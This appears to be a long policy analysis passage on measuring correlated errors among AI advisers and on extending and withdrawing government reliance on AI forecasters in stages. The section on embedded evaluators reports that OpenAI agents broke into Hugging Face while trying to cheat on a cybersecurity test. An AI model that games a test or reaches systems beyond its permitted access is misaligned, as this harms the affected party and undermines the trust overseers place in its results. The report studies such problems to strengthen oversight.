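The first bracket is misjudgment and the second is luck, which is the same for everyone who answers the question. If two forecasters' misjudgments are unrelated and each has variance *V*, and luck has variance *U*, their errors correlate at *U*/(*U* + *V*). Two forecasters who both say 50% on a series of fair coin flips have *V* = 0, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither misjudged the odds.

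The effect is large on ordinary questions too. On events with a true chance of 80%, luck has a variance of 0.16. If two forecasters are each off by 20 points, misjudgment adds 0.04 to the variance of each one's errors. If their misjudgments are unrelated, their errors still correlate at 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, which is higher than Spiro's figure. Averaging three such forecasters would cut the part of the Brier score that comes from misjudgment by two-thirds, from 0.04 to 0.013.

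Spiro's data allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, and that score includes luck, so luck can account for at most about 0.084. The variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16. If luck made up the full 0.084, the models' misjudgments would correlate at about 0.5. Three models would then count as about 1.5 independent judgments, and adding more models would never bring the total to 2. Part of the remaining correlation may come from recent news that none of the models had, because they answered using only the question and its background text.

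The same problem affects Spiro's comparison with people. An earlier study found that errors in human crowds typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but Spiro did not measure the correlation among human forecasters on the 568 questions. People answering those questions would also have shared the luck, so the gap in correlation between people and models may be narrower than it looks. A ministry can avoid this problem by testing an AI verifier on planted violations, because the right answers are then known and luck plays no part.

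### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Models may also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right. Each model is right 65% of the time overall, so an analyst who knew only that figure and assumed independence would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 54.5% of questions. The actual rate would be 72.5%, even if the models err independently on each question.

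Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, a paper on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that fail alike. Garg also worked on the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, and the new paper used data from the same two leaderboards. When the baseline accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

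That does not prove that the models are independent, because the analysis has to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models fail on the same questions for a shared reason, those questions will look hard. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but the correlation grew as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. On the leaderboard with more varied models, some shared structure remained, and it followed which developers had built the models. On the other leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence.

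Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Measured this way, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. However, a question that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

The cause of shared errors makes little difference to how much a planner should be reassured by her advisers' agreement. If ten advisers all fail on the same question, their agreement is misleading whether they copied one another or each found it hard. The cause does matter when she decides what to do next. If the questions are hard, a new adviser will probably fail on them too, so she needs better evidence or a more cautious policy. If the advisers share a gap in their training, an adviser with different training could get the questions right.

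### Combining models with different errors

Two studies from 2026 support choosing advisers for their differences. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work at the forecasting start-up Mantic, asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, the best combination was two forecasts from a model Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

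Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could stand in for the other. These differences are small for 113 questions, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best of 101 possible teams of models on the same questions they used for scoring, so some of the winner's lead is probably luck.

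*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A simple statistical method that weighted each model based on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were and at −0.08 with its individual accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Even the best combination barely beat a constant 50%, so the study offers evidence about how to weight models but doesn't justify relying on these ones.

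Differences between forecasters help because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread (variance). If forecasters say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by the spread of 0.01. But as Douven points out, this identity does not show that adding variety improves accuracy. A forecaster who picks numbers at random also adds spread, but usually adds more error than the spread removes. A ministry should therefore look for an adviser that is reasonably accurate and wrong on different questions from its existing advisers.

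### Whether people pick up the models' errors

The planner's ten agencies lose their independence only if their staff adopt the models' mistakes. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro accounted for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

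That is weak evidence that people resist the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, keep score of their predictions and were far more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy the models. An official with a deadline and no track record may behave more like the education experts who followed a harsh AI score.

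Spiro also compared how much people and models overestimated the likelihood of events in five subject areas. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT, when people could hardly have learned them from the models. The correlation disappeared after ChatGPT, although five subject areas are too few to say why. Spiro attributes the earlier similarity to models learning existing human biases from their training text. If so, a model may repeat an official's own mistake when she asks it to check her first impression, and people who never use AI will also share some of the models' errors.

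### A regulator, a negotiation and a crisis

Shared errors are especially damaging when one institution exists to catch another's mistakes. Suppose an AI laboratory uses a model to look for flaws in its safety plan, and the regulator uses a model to review the same plan. Each misses a share *m* of the flaws, and their misses correlate at *r*. The share that both miss is then

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

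If the laboratory's and the regulator's reviews each missed 20% of flaws, and their misses were independent, 4% of flaws would get past both. If they used models from different suppliers whose misses correlated at 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, about 10% would. If both used the same model in the same way, the regulator would catch nothing that the laboratory had missed. The distortion that Kim and colleagues found would make this worse, because a regulator's AI judge would tend to pass wrong answers from models similar to itself.

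In a treaty negotiation, an AI mediator and each side's AI delegate might all check the draft for loopholes. If each misses 30% independently, only 2.7% will escape all three. But if half of each model's misses, or 15% of all loopholes, are of a kind that no current model notices, slightly more than 15% will escape all three, and adding ten more models could not bring the figure below 15%. If one state also has its lawyers read the draft without AI, it may find a loophole that the other side has missed, keep quiet, and use it later.

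A crisis involving many states poses a different danger. Suppose twenty governments each have a 10% chance of mistaking a rival's military exercise for the start of an attack. On average, two will be wrong, whether they judge separately or all follow one model.

| | Twenty separate judgments | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of governments that misread the exercise | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least half misread it | about 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 10 |
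| Chance that at least one misreads it | 88% | 10% |

An auditor who checked each government's record separately would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. The auditor would have to compare the governments' answers on the same event to discover that they are all wrong at the same time. Investors who trusted the same credit ratings also risked being wrong together.

### When sharing a model helps

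The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the standard theory of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their argument that a shared method of scoring candidates can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than separate, less precise judgments would. Each firm sees that the shared model is more accurate than its own staff, but has no reason to consider the harm of making the same mistakes as its competitors.

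Kim and colleagues tested several exceptions to the theory in a simulated job market. In one experiment, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With twenty firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. But when the simulation matched each applicant to at most one job, applicants on average got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their shared errors, and worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

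A hiring market is a poor guide to diplomacy, but the crisis table also includes an exception in which sharing a model helps. If a single alarmed government could start a war, following one shared model would cut the chance of that from 88% to 10%. But if the main danger is that no government stays calm enough to restrain the others, sharing the model greatly increases that danger.

A shared model can also give rivals a common reference point. Suppose two states must decide whether an unusual training run breaks their agreement. With independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, they will disagree in 18% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. With a shared adviser they will never disagree, but both will be wrong in 10%. Sharing is better if a joint mistake is less than twice as harmful as a dispute. That is probably true of minor reporting breaches that inspectors can correct later,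 but very unlikely for a hidden project to build superintelligence.

Goldhaber's plan for wise AI advisers depends on this benefit, since he wants advisers to share enough methods for rivals to trust one another's advice. But the more methods they share, the less evidence their agreement provides. Two states could get some of the benefits of both shared methods and independent judgment by having a jointly chosen model settle routine questions and separate teams check a random sample of its answers.

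### Making judgments more independent

Easy ways of adding variety have mostly failed. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.18 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding a copy of a judge that differed only in the random starting point of its training raised the panel's effective number of judges by just 0.11.

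Adding judges from a second supplier helps more, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, were models from Anthropic and Google. Kohli calculates that lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine from 2.2 to 3.5.

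Training advisers on different data can make their judgments more independent in a way that merely choosing advisers from different companies cannot. Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by an algorithm's random choices, which repeated runs can reduce, from failures caused by gaps in the training data, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Suppose one treaty violation in 1,000 uses a certain method of concealment. A set of 1,000 random examples has a 37% chance of including no case of it, and every model trained on that set would then lack the same knowledge. With 3,000 examples, the chance falls to 5%. The theorem concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the reasoning applies to advisers that learned about arms control from the same public texts. A government could add material that other developers lack, such as closed archives, inspection records or the results of its own exercises.

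A human team that works without AI may add more than any number of additional models. Suppose ten AI-based assessments have errors that correlate at 0.77, so they count as 1.26 independent assessments. Ten more would raise the figure to 1.28. Now suppose a human team is as accurate as any one of the models, and its errors correlate with theirs at 0.2. If the planner gives the team's estimate half the weight, the figure rises to 1.82. The team has to record its answer before it sees the models' output. If it sees the output first and the correlation rises to 0.77, its contribution disappears.

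Both human figures are assumptions, and both are open to doubt. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators count as about four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. But the human majority also defined the right answer, which favours the humans. Spiro's comparison of biases suggests that people and models share some mistakes even when people never consult AI. The ministry should therefore measure how often its own team gets the same cases wrong as its models.

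Programs written by separate people can fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate, but when Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs, several failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. A vote among the programs would therefore remove fewer errors than if they had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the result to programmers who understood ambiguous instructions in the same way, chose similar designs and reasoned alike.

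*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if the failures had been independent. Many programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

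Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote is good at removing failures that only one program makes. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as most of the faulty programs did alone. A ministry can expect the same from a panel of AI advisers, which will protect it from errors that only one model makes but not from an error that most of them share.

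In both experiments, every programmer worked from the same specification. Ten agencies given an identically worded question have a similar weakness, because a badly framed question can mislead all of them. If the brief asks only which training ceiling is best, the agencies might all fail to point out that the rival doesn't need large training runs. The ministry can ask two or three teams to write their own questions from the underlying problem, and give each team different source material.

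The ministry can then measure how much independence it has gained. The agencies would list the models they use and answer the same set of about 200 cases with known answers, since Kohli's estimates stabilized at about that number. The ministry would calculate the correlation between the agencies' errors and repeat this whenever a supplier replaces a model, because agencies that relied on different models last year may now all use the same one.

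## Extending reliance in stages and taking it back

A ministry that has measured its advisers' shared errors still has to decide how much authority to give each one. It can limit the harm from a wrong choice by increasing its reliance in stages and using the evidence from each stage to guide the next. It should also decide in advance what would make it reduce that reliance.

### Five stages

After testing a system on past cases, the ministry moves to shadow running, recording the system's answers on live cases without letting them affect decisions. Officials start reading the answers only at a later stage, and the system starts making decisions only after that.

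| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Who judges | What triggers a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | A written claim about one use, and a version the supplier has stopped changing | The ministry's evaluators, using unpublished files | Signs that the model knew the outcomes, or a score no better than quoting the usual rate. The ministry then rejects the system. |
| Shadow running | A clear win over the usual rate on past cases | A scorer outside the unit that wants the system, such as the national statistics office | A new version or gaps in the log. The count then starts again. |
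| Advice read after officials have recorded their own view | A lead over the ministry's analysts on live cases that luck would rarely produce | The outside scorer | Officials' revised forecasts are worse than their first ones. The system returns to shadow running. |
| Limited authority with a working fallback | Advice that improved officials' forecasts, and a rehearsal in which staff did the job without the system | The outside scorer, and a named official who answers for mistakes and can refuse | A bad quarter, by a margin fixed in advance, or a failed rehearsal. The system returns to giving advice. |
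| General reliance | A full year of limited authority without a step back | The national audit office | A bad quarter, or the loss of the staff who could take over. The system returns to limited authority. |

From shadow running onwards, someone outside the unit that uses the system judges the results, because that unit saves time by keeping the system. How strong the evidence must be at each stage depends on the use, and the threshold is much lower for routine paperwork than for treaty verification.

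### One forecaster from first test to routine use

Suppose laboratories in both states of the slowdown agreement send the ministry 100 reports a month on their computing capacity, and about 20 arrive late or incomplete. Analysts estimate each report's chance of being late or incomplete, and their unit uses the estimates to plan follow-up work. Their Brier score is 0.140, better than the 0.160 they would get by always answering 20%. A supplier offers an AI forecaster to make these estimates. All the figures here are invented.

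The ministry first takes 300 unpublished reports from last year's files. The forecaster gets one attempt and scores 0.125, which is enough to justify a live trial.

Shadow running takes five months. The forecaster logs a probability for each of 500 reports, and only the outside scorer sees them. Its score averages 0.120, a lead of 0.020 over the analysts. If the score difference on a single report has a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for that lead runs from 0.007 to 0.033. But the reports come from five companies that each file 20 a month. If the score differences within a company's monthly batch correlate at 0.05, the 500 reports amount to 256 effective judgments. The interval then widens to between 0.002 and 0.038, and the forecaster narrowly passes.

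For the next four months, officials record their own forecast for each report, read the AI system's forecast, and may then revise their own. Their first forecasts score 0.140 on average and their revised ones 0.128. The AI system alone again scores 0.120. If officials read its forecast first, the ministry would have no record of their unaided forecasts and could not tell whether the advice helps.

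The ministry now gives the forecaster one decision, choosing the 20 reports that staff telephone laboratories about before the deadline. These calls change the outcomes, so a forecast can score badly even if it was right. For example, if the forecaster puts the chance of lateness at 70%, staff call, and the report arrives on time, the forecast scores a poor 0.49. The ministry therefore picks 20 reports at random each month, calls nobody about them, has both the analysts and the forecaster estimate them, and scores only those estimates. It now gathers evidence at a fifth of the earlier rate, although the forecaster's mistakes have begun to have consequences.

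The ministry decides in advance that the forecaster will lose its authority if it falls more than 0.02 behind the analysts over three months, or 60 scored reports. A forecaster that is still 0.02 better than the analysts would lose its authority through bad luck in about 2% of quarters, while one that has become 0.04 worse than them would lose it in about 85%.

Seven months in, after the laboratories have switched to a new reporting form, the forecaster finishes a quarter 0.03 behind. The analysts take over the calls the same week, which they can do because they have kept forecasting. To rebuild the record faster, the ministry leaves half the reports uncalled instead of a fifth. After nine months and 450 scored reports, the forecaster has regained its lead and starts a fresh year of limited authority. It reaches general reliance after 38 months instead of the planned 22.

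The ministry then uses the forecaster's list to decide which reports to call about, the order in which inspectors open late reports, and how to staff the unit. It still makes no calls about some reports, and it works without the system for one month each year. Forethought worries about "epistemic dependency", in which people who rely on AI tools slowly lose their critical reasoning. The month without the system would show whether the analysts' scores have fallen.

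All of this evidence concerns late paperwork. If the ministry wants the forecaster to predict whether a stricter ceiling would deter an outside laboratory, it has to start over by testing the forecaster on past cases. So few such questions resolve each year that the ministry might never have enough evidence to use the forecaster for more than advice.

### Whether human review helps

The officials in the example improved their forecasts by reading the AI system's advice, but they would have done better to copy it. Let *H* be the officials' Brier score, *A* the AI system's, and *D* the average squared difference between their forecasts. The plain average of the two forecasts scores

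(*H* + *A*)/2 − *D*/4,

which is better than the AI system alone only if *D* is more than 2(*H* − *A*). With a gap of 0.02 between the scores, *D* must exceed 0.04, so the two must typically disagree by more than 20 percentage points. If they typically differ by 15 points, the average scores 0.124. The best possible weight for the officials is then about 6%, and it improves on the AI system's score by less than 0.0001.

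*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 University of Michigan study by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, found a similar pattern among business forecasters. Language models and people predicted which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures had launched after the models' training data ended, and the fundraising was still under way. The human forecasters included 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs. The correlation between human rankings and the final results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, while the best model reached 0.74. Adding human judgment lowered accuracy, and no combination of people and AI beat the best model alone.

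With only thirty ventures, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.87. People judging a crowdfunding page also have little private information to contribute, whereas a diplomat may have spoken to the other side that morning.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a much wider review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reached a similar result. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations gained when the people alone outperformed the AI system, and lost when the AI system outperformed the people. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

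Other experiments have found large benefits because they made a different comparison. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Those with an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker chatbot that gave no probabilities. One of the two advanced assistants had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, yet it still helped. These results are compatible with the Michigan finding because the study compared people who had good AI help with people who had little. A ministry should make both comparisons. If officials with the system do better than officials without it, the ministry has a reason to adopt it. If they do worse than the system alone, routinely revising its forecasts is wasted effort.

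Human review might still be worthwhile if it catches rare, gross errors. The ministry can test this during the advice stage, before anything depends on the forecasts, by secretly reversing 20 of the 400. If officials correct seven, the true catch rate probably lies between 18% and 57%. In that case, the ministry should not call human review a reliable safeguard, and should look for automatic checks to catch the errors officials miss.

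Officials can add most when they know something the forecaster doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may predict well whether a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too often. The ministry can require officials to write down the fact the system lacked before they override a forecast, and can score those overrides separately. If the overrides have made forecasts worse on average after a year, the ministry should narrow the grounds for them.

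### What makes a track record independent

Each stage of reliance depends on a record that the supplier could not have influenced. Four conditions protect that record, and examples with small numbers illustrate what goes wrong without them.

*Someone other than the supplier chooses the questions.* A supplier could fill a test with events that have a 2% chance of happening. Answering 2% every time would score about 0.02, which looks much better than the analysts' 0.140 but requires no skill.

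*The forecaster logs its answers before the outcomes are known.* A supplier can deposit a digital fingerprint of its forecasts with a third party, who can later confirm that nobody has altered them. The third party also needs to count the deposits, because a supplier forecasting ten yes-or-no questions could otherwise deposit a fingerprint for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and later reveal only the correct set.

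Every version a supplier tests has to be counted. Suppose a supplier runs 20 versions of a system that is no better than the analysts, each on a different set of 100 questions. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used above, luck alone would give the best version an apparent lead of about 0.028, more than the real lead in the earlier example.

*The scorer has no stake in the result.* Some outcomes are ambiguous, such as a report that arrives on time with a page missing. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the scorer rules that the event happened and 0.49 if not. Over 100 questions, ten generous rulings on such forecasts would improve the average by 0.04.

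### The records and auditors that exist

Public forecasting benchmarks come closest to meeting these conditions. Their organisers choose the questions, log the answers in advance and publish the results. Metaculus (2026) also runs the major models with one standard prompt, so no supplier's special preparation affects that leaderboard. But a ministry buys a complete product with its own search tools and instructions, and the underlying model's score may not apply to it. Metaculus also offers its own forecasting tool, so another organisation should score any contest between that tool and its rivals.

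Published research is harder to use as a record. Xu and colleagues describe an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found some omitted the software built around the model, and none of the eight papers on AI agents reported what their forecasts cost to produce. Without these details, a ministry cannot reproduce the results or know whether it could afford to.

No comparable public record exists for mediators or verifiers. The newer schemes that send outsiders into AI companies examine safety, not the quality of advice, but they show how much independence a powerful developer will accept. A ministry would need similar access to find out whether a supplier had trained its AI adviser to please users.

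In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, including safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. Progress has been slow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. No auditor could have built up a record by then. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but a ministry should ask the same question.

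Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access comparable to an employee's, have got further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them on 12 September, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, made the same promise. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

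In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The best-documented terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

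| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. |
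| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December with selected models and tests. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access. | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's restrictions on employee discussions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the researchers and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself confirms that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff.

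Funding evaluators is a further difficulty. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for evaluators' access or reporting, or settled how to fund evaluators.

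METR has already shown that an outside reviewer with deep access can disagree with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a companion report found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

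However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others accelerate. He also said that this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, so it cannot count as the first result of that scheme.

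The evaluators have had to rely on AI themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The researchers disclosed this, so readers can give the findings less weight, but a treaty inspector under the same time pressure might not disclose it.

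A ministry could use such evaluators if it gave them a specific claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around testing a developer's safety claims. The ministry could add claims about the AI adviser it is buying, for example that the supplier never trained it on ratings from the officials who will judge it.

### Seismic monitoring before the test ban

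Governments have previously come to rely on a verification technology in stages, starting long before any treaty depended on it. In 1976, negotiators in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries might share seismic data to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group held its first worldwide technical trial in 1984, when stations in 37 countries exchanged summary measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves, over the network that weather services use. In a second trial, which reached full scale in 1991, stations also exchanged complete recordings of the waves. A third began in 1995 with a prototype international data centre near Washington, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996.

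The United States and the Soviet Union ran a separate trial to settle a dispute about measurement. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The United States estimated the size of explosions from their seismic signals, using a relationship best known from Nevada. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves more efficiently, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. Estimates that did not allow for this overstated the size of Soviet tests.

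In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each team placed instruments close to the explosion, so both governments had a measured yield to compare with the seismic signal. They signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

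This history supports two choices in the five stages. Rivals tested the method together before either could be sure which side the results would favour. They also checked it where they would use it, because a method calibrated at one site had misled people at another. An AI verifier trained on one country's laboratory records could fail in the same way on another's.

The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and sends data to the member states, but no state can yet demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. The network has therefore spent decades in something like shadow running. In 2006, when it was only partly built, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which yielded less than a kiloton.

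Seismologists could test their instruments on earthquakes, which happen every day and whose times and locations other networks can confirm. AI verifiers have no such natural supply of test cases for detecting hidden training runs, so governments would have to stage them.

### Credit ratings

Financial regulators extended their reliance on credit rating agencies much more casually, and took far longer to withdraw it. These agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, the US Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from holding speculative bonds and referred them to the agencies' manuals to identify such bonds. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the ratings of a few recognised agencies into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Other rules followed, including those for money market funds, so grades that investors had once read as advice now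 limited what they could own.

The credit rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds. Before the 2008 crisis, they gave the same top grade to securities built from risky home loans, though their record with these was short and came from a period of mostly rising house prices. The issuers also paid for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

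In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal agencies a year to review their rules and required them to replace references to credit ratings with other standards, but the replacements took far longer than a year.

| When regulators acted | Rule | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Which securities national banks may hold | The bank's own judgment that the issuer can meet its commitments |
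| 2013 | How much capital banks must hold against securitised loans | A formula based on the underlying loans, including how many are overdue |
| 2015 | What money market funds may buy | The fund's own finding that the credit risk is minimal |
| 2023 | Exemptions from SEC limits on trading during a securities offering | For ordinary bonds, a model's estimate that the chance of default within a year is below 0.055% |

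The last change came almost thirteen years after the law. Each time, regulators had to devise a substitute, and none was clearly better for every firm. A large bank can analyse an issuer itself, but a small one may still rely on the published rating, which regulators allow if it also does its own checks. The 2023 rule replaced ratings with the output of a statistical model. Ratings remain in many private contracts and in state insurance regulation.

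The credit rating agencies' failures were public by 2008, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay in ending reliance on them. Trust lock-in normally works through habit, but here the law required people to keep using the ratings. A ministry can avoid this by listing every rule and contract that mentions its AI forecaster, and giving each one a named substitute and an expiry date. Reliance would then end unless someone acted to renew it, whereas Congress and the regulators had to act to end reliance on the ratings. The ministry should also not assume that a good record on one kind of case carries over to another, as the agencies did when they moved from rating companies to rating mortgage securities.

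### When a crisis will not wait

A government facing an ultimatum cannot run trials for 22 months. Most of that time is waiting for outcomes, so the ministry can run several systems in shadow during quiet years. This carries little risk because nobody acts on the answers. Ministries can also pool their questions. Five ministries that each ask 100 questions a month would collect as many in one month as a single ministry collects in five months, though the gain is smaller if the same events determine the answers in all five ministries.

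Governments can also move through stages quickly when they want to. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment at their summit in December 1987, and both of its explosions had taken place by mid-September 1988.

If a crisis arrives before an AI system has a track record, a ministry may still be right to use it, because the threshold for reliance is low when there is no working procedure to replace. The ministry should grant the system authority for a fixed period, say 30 days, and let that authority lapse unless a named official renews it in writing. It should be nearly as cautious with a system whose long record comes only from years without a crisis.

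### When authority changes the system or the people around it

A reasonable criticism of shadow running is that it tests a system nobody is reacting to. Once the forecaster chooses which laboratories to call, a laboratory with something to hide will learn what keeps it off the list. Forethought expects forecasts that change their own outcomes to become a serious problem only when people trust AI forecasters very much. That may be true of public forecasts, but a ministry faces a small version of the problem as soon as it calls its first laboratory. The random sample of uncalled reports corrects for the effect of the calls, but it does not stop a laboratory from disguising itself. Preventing that would require the adversarial tests described for verifiers.

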